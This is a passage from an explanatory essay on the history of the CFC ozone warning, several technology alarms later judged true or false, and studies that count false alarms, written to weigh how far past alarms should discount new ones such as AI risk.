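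Molina and Rowland calculated that if CFC releases stayed at the 1972 rate, the stratosphere would eventually receive about as many chlorine atoms as there would be nitric oxide molecules from a fleet of supersonic aircraft. Other scientists thought the aircraft's nitric oxide would thin the ozone layer by 6 percent. Molina and Rowland did not estimate the total ozone loss from CFCs.

They also pointed out two limits of their calculation. CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere, so any detected loss would keep growing for some time after releases fell. Five years later, the Charney panel made a similar point about how the ocean delays warming. The second limit, which mattered more, was that they had included only reactions between gases, because scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaves on the surfaces of particles.

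### Estimates that would not settle

Scientists could test most of the chain quickly. Balloon samples in 1975 showed CFC concentrations falling with height much as the theory predicted, and in 1976 the chemist James Anderson detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Laboratories could measure each reaction separately. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had already issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO, 2025). The 1974 paper also found readers, unlike Arrhenius's 1901 reply to his critics. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a commentary on the work, reports that it had been cited 510 times.

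The size of the loss was much harder to establish. The US National Academy of Sciences made several estimates of the share of the world's ozone that CFCs would eventually destroy if releases continued at about their then-current rate.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates moved because chemists kept finding reactions that they had missed or measured badly. In 1976 they realised that chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone, and this lowered the estimate. Then a laboratory found that another reaction ran far faster than assumed, which left more chlorine active and raised the estimate. Further measurements in the early 1980s lowered it again.

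In 1976 the academy had allowed for any loss from 2 to 20 percent, and all its later estimates were within that range. By 1984 the estimate had fallen by about four-fifths in five years, and a reader could easily have concluded that the danger was fading. Anyone who kept the 1976 range in mind would have had less confidence in each new figure. But the range covered only the reactions that chemists knew about.

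### The case for waiting

CFC manufacturers said governments should wait for better evidence. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making the chemicals if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. In 1979 it correctly pointed out that nobody had detected any loss of ozone and that every figure for the loss was a computer projection based on uncertain assumptions. CFCs were also safer than some older refrigerants, which were poisonous or flammable.

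The academy advised in 1976 that the government could wait up to two years for better data before regulating, because a short delay would add little to the ozone loss. Waiting until the loss could be measured was riskier because CFCs last so long. By the time anyone could detect thinning, decades' worth would already be in the air.

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Many American shoppers had already stopped buying aerosols. Propellants were the easiest use of CFCs to replace, and the ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioning, foams or solvents. Those uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when stricter rules began to seem unlikely.

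The record only partly fits the "Deny and Delay Playbook" that Casper and colleagues describe. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was falling outside Antarctica too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont had kept its promise, though it also had commercial reasons to stop, since it expected to sell the replacements. But the standard of evidence it required had delayed the decision by fourteen years.

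### The hole over Halley

Scientists had measured ozone since the 1950s at Halley, a British research station on an ice shelf about 1,600 kilometres from the South Pole. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the October average there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. They had taken time to check the result with a new instrument and against a second station. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but he had only about a year of data and could not show a trend.

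Farman and his colleagues correctly blamed the hole on chlorine, but it otherwise looked little like the loss scientists had expected.

| | Expected before 1985 | Found over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Worldwide, strongest about 40 km up | One region, mostly 12 to 20 km up |
| Season | All year | Mainly September to November |
| Size | A few percent after many decades | About a third by 1984 |
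| Mechanism | Reactions between gases | Reactions on cloud particles |

The second step of Molina and Rowland's cycle needs free oxygen atoms. These are scarce in the lower stratosphere, especially near the pole at the end of winter, when the Sun has barely returned. Models of the time therefore showed almost no ozone loss there.

In 1986 Susan Solomon, who would later work with Santer on the fingerprint of warming, proposed a different route with three colleagues, including Rowland. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. During the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over the continent, and the air cools to about −80°C. Thin clouds of nitric acid and water form, and on the surface of their particles the two harmless compounds react:

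HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid stays in the particles, so little nitrogen dioxide remains to lock the chlorine up again. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When sunlight returns, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone as before. The resulting chlorine monoxide has few oxygen atoms to react with, so it reacts with itself:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

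Two chlorine atoms are then free again, and two ozone molecules have become three molecules of ordinary oxygen. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina described this cycle in 1987. Because two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet, doubling its concentration makes the cycle run four times as fast. That helps explain why the hole deepened so quickly while CFCs were rising fairly steadily. Bromine from fire extinguishers and other sources adds to the loss, and each bromine atom destroys about 50 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

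In 1976, chlorine nitrate made ozone depletion look like a smaller problem, because it held chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone. Over Antarctica, the same compound helped release that chlorine. Knowing that a model leaves something out is therefore not enough to know whether its estimate is too high or too low.

### The story about the satellite

NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept them, according to the NASA scientists who worked on the data. A popular story wrongly holds that NASA missed the hole because the software threw the low readings away. In 1984 the team noticed many more flags than usual in the data for October 1983. A ground station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units, and the mismatch made the team doubt the satellite, but the station's figures were wrong. The team had submitted its findings to a conference when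 the British paper appeared, and the satellite data soon showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

Nobody expected ozone that low, so researchers in both countries first spent time checking their instruments, which was reasonable. Farman reportedly also worried because NASA had far more data and had said nothing. The true version supports a milder claim than the popular one, which people use to show that scientists see only what they expect.

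Rowland and Molina's prediction prompted the balloon flights and the laboratory work on chlorine, as Oreskes and Conway would expect. But the Halley record began about seventeen years before anyone suspected CFCs. The British found the hole because they had kept up a routine measurement for decades without knowing how it would be useful.

### Governments agreed before scientists knew the cause

In 1986 and 1987 scientists still had three serious explanations for the hole. Chlorine might be destroying the ozone, the Sun, very active around 1980, might have created extra nitrogen oxides that destroyed it, or changing winds might have brought up ozone-poor air from below. If chlorine was responsible, the air in the hole would contain a lot of chlorine monoxide and little nitrogen dioxide. Solar activity would have left plenty of nitrogen oxides, and rising air would have carried up gases that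 are common near the ground.

NASA flew research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987 and found chlorine monoxide at more than 100 times its normal level, very little nitrogen dioxide, and signs that the air was sinking. On the flight of 16 September, ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol the same day.

| Date | What scientists had found | What governments did |
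|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A theory, and no measured loss | |
| 1978 | Unsettled estimates, and no measured loss | The US bans most CFC aerosols |
| March 1985 | No published sign of the hole beyond Chubachi's readings | The Vienna Convention commits countries to cooperate on ozone, without cuts |
| May 1985 | The Halley measurements | |
| 16 September 1987 | Three rival explanations, with flights still under way | The Montreal Protocol requires richer countries to halve CFC use by 1999 |
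| 30 September 1987 | First results of the flights point to chlorine | |
| March 1988 | A panel confirms chlorine as the cause and finds losses in the north | |
| June 1990 | | Countries agree to phase out CFCs by 2000 |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because nobody had explained it. They relied on models predicting that growing CFC use would eventually thin the ozone layer everywhere. The hole may still have helped bring about an agreement, since it had frightened the public. But governments agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had settled what caused the hole or reliably detected any loss elsewhere.

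The delegates had an estimate of the harm from ozone loss, which the Charney panel had not provided for warming. By a rule of thumb, 1 percent less ozone lets through about 2 percent more of the ultraviolet that burns skin, so health researchers could turn a forecast of ozone loss into a number of extra skin cancers. The delegates were also acting on a theory that scientists had tested piece by piece for thirteen years. Montreal is therefore a precedent for acting before anyone has attributed an observed harm to its cause, which is a smaller step than acting on an untested mechanism. The first protocol was too weak to stop chlorine from rising, and the phase-out that did so came only after scientists had attributed the harm.

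### Recovery

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that every country has ratified the protocol. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The decline is slow because these substances stay in the atmosphere for a long time. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, its concentration takes about 70 years to halve after releases stop.

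WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assess the science every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. They have since published the executive summary of a new assessment and plan to release the full report at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a web page by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, which helps produce the assessment.

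Some forecasts of ozone recovery have become less hopeful. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research indicating that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The protocol does not limit this use of the chemicals. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), an ABC report on NASA and NOAA findings, puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s.

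One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of a long-term trend, as the last two Antarctic springs show. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres from early September to the end of October. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, told ABC that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10 to 20 percent, if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

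Weather also affects ozone elsewhere. Steinbrecht (2026) reports that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere in 2025 was up to 30 Dobson units below its 1998–2008 average, mainly because of unusual winds. The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a misleading measure of the protocol, which would look too successful judged by 2025 alone and would seem to be failing judged by 2026 alone. Concentrations of the chemicals are a better measure, and they have fallen for about a quarter of a century.

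### Why confirmation came faster than for warming

The main reason was that the ozone hole was enormous. The academy's 1984 estimate implied an eventual loss of about 9 Dobson units out of 300. Natural monthly ozone levels at four places from Leningrad to Australia range from roughly 250 to 450 units (Rowland 2006). Scientists would have needed many years of careful data to detect a 9-unit drop in such a record, but at Halley the October average had dropped by about 100.

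The thinning people expected from the original theory took longer to find. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by about 2 to 3 percent since 1969. The panel had to correct many station records to detect the decline. If Antarctica had been a little warmer, or Halley had stopped measuring, researchers in the late 1980s would have been arguing over a small trend in messy data, much as climate scientists were arguing over the warming trend Hansen reported.

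The hole was also easier to explain than warming. It returned every spring, so scientists could propose a cause one year and fly into the hole to test it the next. The rival explanations predicted different gases in the same air, and instruments could measure those gases directly. CFCs come almost entirely from industry, whereas the climate has many natural influences. Most of the chemistry happens within weeks of the Sun's return, while the ocean delays warming by decades. The closest equivalent evidence for the cause of warming was the cooling of the upper stratosphere, which nobody was measuring when it began.

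The ozone case is therefore weak evidence of how long other theoretical risks take to confirm. Scientists could test each reaction in Molina and Rowland's theory in a laboratory. A chlorine atom behaves the same way in a flask as in the stratosphere, provided that the flask reproduces the conditions there, including the cloud particles. Nobody can measure any part of the theory that a capable AI would seek power so cleanly. Researchers can experiment on today's systems, but they have to argue about whether the results apply to much more capable ones.

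The first severe loss was also fortunate in its timing and place. It occurred over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and the hole closed again each summer. Governments had time to strengthen the protocol before similar losses reached populated regions. Simulations published by Newman and colleagues in 2009 suggest that, if CFC use had kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Governments would not have that time with a risk whose first serious harm is worldwide and permanent.

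## Technology alarms that proved false

Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs borrowed some of its chemistry from an earlier warning that a fleet of supersonic airliners would thin the ozone layer. People often count the airliner warning as a false alarm, along with fears about genetic engineering, oil fires, power lines, self-copying machines and famine. Not all of these are false alarms in the strict sense, which excludes warnings of harm that a response prevented.

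### Supersonic airliners and ozone, 1971

Around 1970 the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic airliner and expected companies to build about 500 of the planes, which would cruise in the stratosphere at 20 kilometres. In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that their exhaust would thin the world's ozone by 3 to 23 percent, and by up to half near the busiest routes.

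Jet engines give off nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in a cycle much like the one that chlorine follows:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The supersonic fleet would have put about as much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere each year as nature does. Few experts had considered this, because they were worrying about water vapour from the engines. In March 1971 a government advisory panel voted down Johnston's motion that nitrogen oxides might matter. Two scientists had told the panel that the ozone loss would be only 1.8 percent. In *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, Johnston (1981) recalls noticing that they had used a reaction rate 10,000 times too high. When he corrected it and updated one other rate, the same calculation gave a loss of 49 percent.

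Congress stopped paying for the prototypes that month, after a debate mostly about cost and sonic booms. Johnston did not publish his warning until August, so it cannot have caused the cancellation. Congress responded to the warning by funding a large research programme, which in 1975 recommended cutting the engines' nitrogen oxides sixty-fold. The programme also found that chlorine destroys ozone, and Molina and Rowland used that finding a year after it was made.

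The calculated effect on ozone then changed direction twice.

| Date | Calculated effect on global ozone | What the calculation rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3 to 4% loss | Water vapour only |
| 1971 | 3 to 23% loss | Nitrogen oxides, with a guess at how far they spread |
| 1975 | 12% loss | A model that included winds |
| About 1978 to 1980 | A gain | New laboratory rates for reactions involving hydrogen |
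| 1989 | About 20% loss | Better rates, and the dirtier engines of 1988 |

Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high in the stratosphere but help to make it lower down. In the 1970s chemists put the altitude where the effect reverses at about 13 kilometres, well below where supersonic airliners would fly. New measurements of the reaction rates moved it above 20 kilometres, so the same exhaust appeared to create ozone. When laboratories measured the rates again by better methods, the altitude dropped back to 12 to 14 kilometres and the calculations again showed a loss. Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, note that the calculated loss in 1988 was about the same as in 1974.

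Nobody built the fleet of supersonic airliners. About a dozen Concordes flew, too few to affect the ozone layer measurably. The prediction depended on that fleet being built, so the absence of damage doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Anyone who had looked only at the 1979 estimates would have called it refuted.

The size of the harm would have depended on the engines and the number of aircraft. In *Nitrogen Oxides From High-Altitude Aircraft*, Johnston, Kinnison and Wuebbles (1989) thought that better engines might cut emissions tenfold, in which case their model gave an ozone loss of about 3 percent. In a NASA study, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues calculated that 100 aircraft would slightly increase ozone. In *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* (1999), the IPCC still predicted a loss from supersonic fleets, and found that with clean engines most of it would come from water vapour,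 which had been the concern in 1970.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move a gene from one species into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists warned of its possible dangers in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974). They pointed out that researchers were growing the new DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Genes for antibiotic resistance, for toxins or from cancer-causing viruses might therefore spread among people or animals. The scientists gave no probability, and said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

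A group of molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Scientists complied, though many protested. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to lift the moratorium under strict conditions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conditions into rules in 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of laboratory, the highest with airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. For riskier work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that sunlight or bile would kill.

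The feared harm from recombinant DNA research did not appear. In June 1977, experts at a workshop agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978 and then adjusted them about every three months. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health and that most such work was no longer regulated.

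The alarm about recombinant DNA proved false because the bacteria were much weaker, and the technique less novel, than people had feared. An inserted gene adds less than a thousandth to a bacterium's DNA, and species turned out to exchange genes in nature too. The microbiologist Bernard Davis reasoned in advance that an altered organism would compete badly outside the laboratory. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

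The people who raised the alarm had not been confident of disaster either. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Berg said in 2015 that the committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk but that "nobody could say zero risk".

Some researchers lost months of work to the precautions on recombinant DNA, but the precautions were easy to undo. Berg and Singer credit them with winning public trust and preventing restrictive laws. Congress considered 16 bills in 1977 and passed none. However, the precautions might not have worked if the danger had been real. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their makers had believed.

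The alarm over genetic engineering proved false for the work with K-12, a harmless bacterium, but not for the whole field. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice started with a dangerous virus, mousepox. They added one gene to it, and the modified virus killed many mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox.

### The Kuwait oil fires, 1991

In January 1991, as the Gulf War approached, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that Iraq might set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and that the smoke could disrupt farming in South Asia. He compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused a year of failed harvests in parts of Europe and North America.

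Sagan took the theory from his work on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if cities burned in a nuclear war. Black smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so the smoke rises. If it rises above the clouds, rain cannot wash it out and it can block sunlight for months. On the same television programme Fred Singer, the physicist who opposed early action on climate, said the smoke would rise only about 3,000 feet (900 metres) and rain would remove it within days.

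Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells alight in 1991, and firefighters capped the last burning well in November. Carl Sagan had warned that the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia, though his forecast did not change the course of the war. Near the fires, the sky was dark at midday and temperatures fell by several degrees. But research aircraft found most of the smoke below about 6 kilometres, and the Asian monsoon showed no clear effect. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

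Sagan's prediction failed because the smoke did not rise as high as his theory required. Hundreds of separate fires did not produce the single huge updraught the theory needed, and the smoke contained salt from the wells, which attracts water and helps rain remove the smoke. A British Met Office group had modelled the case and reported in May 1991 that a serious disturbance of the monsoon was unlikely. Singer underestimated how high the smoke would rise but was right about the consequence, so his record on climate would have been a poor reason to ignore him here.

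Few people dispute that the forecast for Asia was false, but the heating mechanism is real. In 2017, storms above Canadian wildfires carried smoke to about 12 kilometres, and sunlight then heated it and lifted it to about 23 kilometres. The Kuwait fires are therefore weak evidence about nuclear winter, which depends on how high smoke from burning cities would rise before sunlight began to lift it.

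### Power lines and childhood leukaemia, 1979

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were two to three times as likely as other children to have lived near high-current wiring. They suspected that the wiring's magnetic fields were the cause. A series of articles in *The New Yorker* in 1989 spread the fear nationwide.

The alarm that magnetic fields from electrical wiring cause leukaemia began with a statistical link, and nobody who raised it could explain how the fields would cause the disease. Arrhenius, by contrast, started from a physical mechanism. Physicists objected that the fields in most homes are too weak to break chemical bonds and hundreds of times weaker than the Earth's own, though the Earth's field is steady and those from wiring alternate 50 or 60 times a second.

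Congress funded a national research programme on the magnetic fields from power lines in 1992, and California's education officials advised schools to keep a distance from high-voltage lines. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute published a study that measured the fields in the homes of more than 600 children with leukaemia and found little evidence of a link. In 2000 researchers who pooled nine studies found no added risk for 99.2 percent of children, but about twice the usual risk for the 0.8 percent with the strongest fields.

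That doubling is why the label "false" is disputed. In 2002 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed these fields as "possibly carcinogenic", and nobody has fully explained the doubling. It may come from how researchers recruited families, since poorer households more often live near power lines and less often agree to take part as healthy comparisons. In Britain the extra cases near power lines faded after the 1970s although the lines remained, which also suggests a cause other than the fields.

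Even if the fields did cause the doubling, and 0.8 percent of children faced twice the normal risk, the fields would account for only about 0.8 percent of all cases. The common hazard in ordinary homes that alarmed parents did not exist.

### Self-replicating nanomachines, 1986

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies could consume the living world, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

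Drexler calculated that if a self-copying machine and its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, though he added that they would run out of raw materials long before that.

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up such research. Governments did not follow his advice, though an institute that Drexler had co-founded drew up safety guidelines that ruled out machines that could copy themselves in the wild. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that the machines were impossible because any mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with precision.

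Nobody has built a machine of the kind Drexler described. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix played down the risk of an accident, writing that factories based on nanotechnology would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so no one would be likely to build them by mistake. They worried more about people deliberately making weapons.

The arithmetic assumed unlimited growth, but real replicators face limits. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes, and they have not consumed the planet because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that fast-spreading replicators would also give off enough heat for people to notice. These limits make the worst case less likely but do not rule it out. As with the supersonic fleet, the condition in the warning has not been met, so the warning is better described as unconfirmed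 than false.

### Ehrlich's famines, 1968

In *The Population Bomb* (1968) the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

Ehrlich was extrapolating from population growth. The world had about 3.5 billion people, and their number was growing by about 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles a population in 35 years. He thought food production could not keep up. Recent events seemed to support his view, since India had suffered two severe droughts in the mid-1960s and depended on American grain.

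He wanted governments to limit births, by compulsion if persuasion failed, and backed a proposal to stop sending food to countries, including India, that its authors thought were beyond saving. Many others shared his fear, and it shaped policy. In the mid-1970s Indian officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. The sterilisations did more direct harm than any other response described here, though India's birth-control programme began long before the book.

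Famines in the 1970s killed perhaps a few million people, notably in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, not hundreds of millions. The world's population did double, in about 43 years, but the grain harvest more than doubled. New varieties of wheat and rice raised yields, and birth rates fell.

Ehrlich later argued that these crops had only bought time, and that his scenarios were never predictions. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, also said it gave the world a breathing space. But Ehrlich had written that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", which rules out the defence that a response averted them. Farmers in India were already planting the new wheat before the book appeared. The forecast was false, whether or not the longer-run worry about population is justified.

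### The year-2000 bug, partly averted by repair

Many older computer programs stored a year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. The date passed with few serious failures, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

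The Y2K bug was real, and engineers could confirm it by setting a test computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Almost no other warning can be checked so well. Well before 2000, some shops' card terminals rejected cards that expired that year. Engineers missed other faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results about their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. American intelligence also lost some of its ability to process satellite images for several days.

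The best evidence that the Y2K alarm was exaggerated comes from places that prepared little. Italy started late and Russia spent a small fraction of what the United States did, yet neither suffered a breakdown. Many small American firms did nothing in advance and fixed whatever stopped working. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded from cases like these that much of the money was wasted.

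The comparison with Russia is weaker than it looks because Russia relied less on computers and so had less to lose. Late starters could also use software that American companies had already corrected. A small shop that can fix its till in an afternoon is a poor guide to the risks at a bank with decades of old code, where errors would spread through millions of accounts.

General collapse did not happen even in countries that made few repairs, which is good evidence against the forecasts that predicted it but poor evidence that large institutions could have skipped the work. The warning was right about the fault, and its milder forms were probably right about the harm from ignoring it.

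### Igniting the atmosphere, an alarm that theory cleared

In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb considered Edward Teller's suggestion that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the air next to it, the reaction could spread around the planet, and no experiment could safely test whether this would happen.

The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. They calculated that the loss was larger at every temperature, so a patch of burning air would cool and go out. They went ahead with the first test in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

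Accounts differ about how sure the Manhattan Project physicists were that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. According to AI Impacts, the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton had told her he would stop the project if the odds of ignition were worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, rejected any such figure in 1976 and said that ignition was "simply impossible". Even a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 meant an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths.

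A calculation can also be wrong because it omits something. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times its expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere was more reliable than that forecast, because it needed only one inequality to hold, not an exact answer. The Los Alamos report that set out the argument in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, still called for further work because the argument was complex and the data were thin.

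In 1999, newspapers suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might destroy the Earth. Physicists responded that cosmic rays had struck the Moon with comparable energy for billions of years without destroying it. One group put the risk below 2 in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that, with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed an expected 120 deaths, more than anyone would accept from an ordinary experiment. Even when theory shows that a disaster is very unlikely, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

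### How the alarms compare

The table scores each warning on what people could know at about the time. In place of the refuting result, one of the four earlier tests, it uses whether the people who gave the warning had answered the main objection. Having a stated mechanism hardly separates the cases, since only the power-line alarm lacked one altogether and the famine forecast relied on a trend. Having answered the main objection separates them better, because the people who warned about supersonic airliners and the year-2000 bug had good replies to their critics, and those are two of the cases that least deserve the label "false". This scoring is easier in hindsight than it would have been for a reader in 1971.

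| Alarm | Stated mechanism | Quantity | Main objection answered | Early sign | Is "false" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | 3 to 23% less ozone | Yes, though estimates later reversed twice | None possible without a fleet | Disputed, as nobody built the fleet |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | None | No | None appeared | Yes for the laboratory strain |
| Kuwait oil fires | Yes | Only a comparison with Tambora | No | Smoke stayed low | Yes for Asia |
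| Power lines | No | Two to three times the risk | No | A weak statistical link | Disputed for the strongest fields |
| Nanomachines | In outline | A doubling time | In part | None | Disputed, as nobody built the machines |
| Famine | No, a trend | Hundreds of millions of deaths | No | Indian droughts, but also rising yields | Yes, on its own terms |
| Year-2000 bug | Yes | A date, but no agreed cost | Yes, by running clocks forward | Failures before 2000 | No, repairs averted part of the harm |
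| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | Energy gained against energy lost | No, the objection won | None possible | Yes, and physicists knew it beforehand |

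## How large a discount the record of alarms supports

The eight alarms just described are famous, and famous cases are a poor guide to how often such warnings fail. Discounting a new warning because earlier ones were false requires a base rate, and the only way to get one is to count past alarms. Sceptics often skip this step. CSIS dismisses every panic before the one over AI as mistaken, and Palladium writes that demand for technological apocalypses has been much greater than supply, but neither gives a total. A few researchers have sorted lists of past alarms into true and false, and their results differ enormously.

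### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a book of cases in which governments had ignored warnings that proved right. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had acted on warnings that proved wrong, but no suitable ones emerged. In the second volume, published in 2013, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen (not the climate scientist James Hansen) and Tickner, examined 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

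Hansen and Tickner found the cases by interviewing experts and searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation". A handful of writers supplied most of the cases, including Aaron Wildavsky, the critic of precaution whom Thierer draws on. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, then for journal articles. Where experts disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually did not call the alarm false.

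| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | No government acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked another | 7 | Nuclear power |
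| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted on a risk that did not exist | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was the most damaging of the four false positives. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. One soldier died. Scientists believed that new strains typically appeared at low levels late in one season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and they knew of no exceptions. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. They did so because a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was appearing in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared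 with fewer than one in a million others.

The other three did less damage. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that most scientists now think does not occur in people. They also held back food irradiation, though later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return in force. Only saccharin and irradiation were alarms about a technology.

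Four out of 88 understates the rate of false alarms because it counts only mistaken regulations, and many false alarms never lead to a regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and ten of the twelve scientists who had suggested one withdrew their support. The warning still frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it is missing from the four only because no government withdrew the vaccine. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the total would be 15 of 88, or 17 percent. They were probably not all false, since the group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device blamed for serious infections. If every undecided case also turned out to be false, the total would be 47, or 53 percent.

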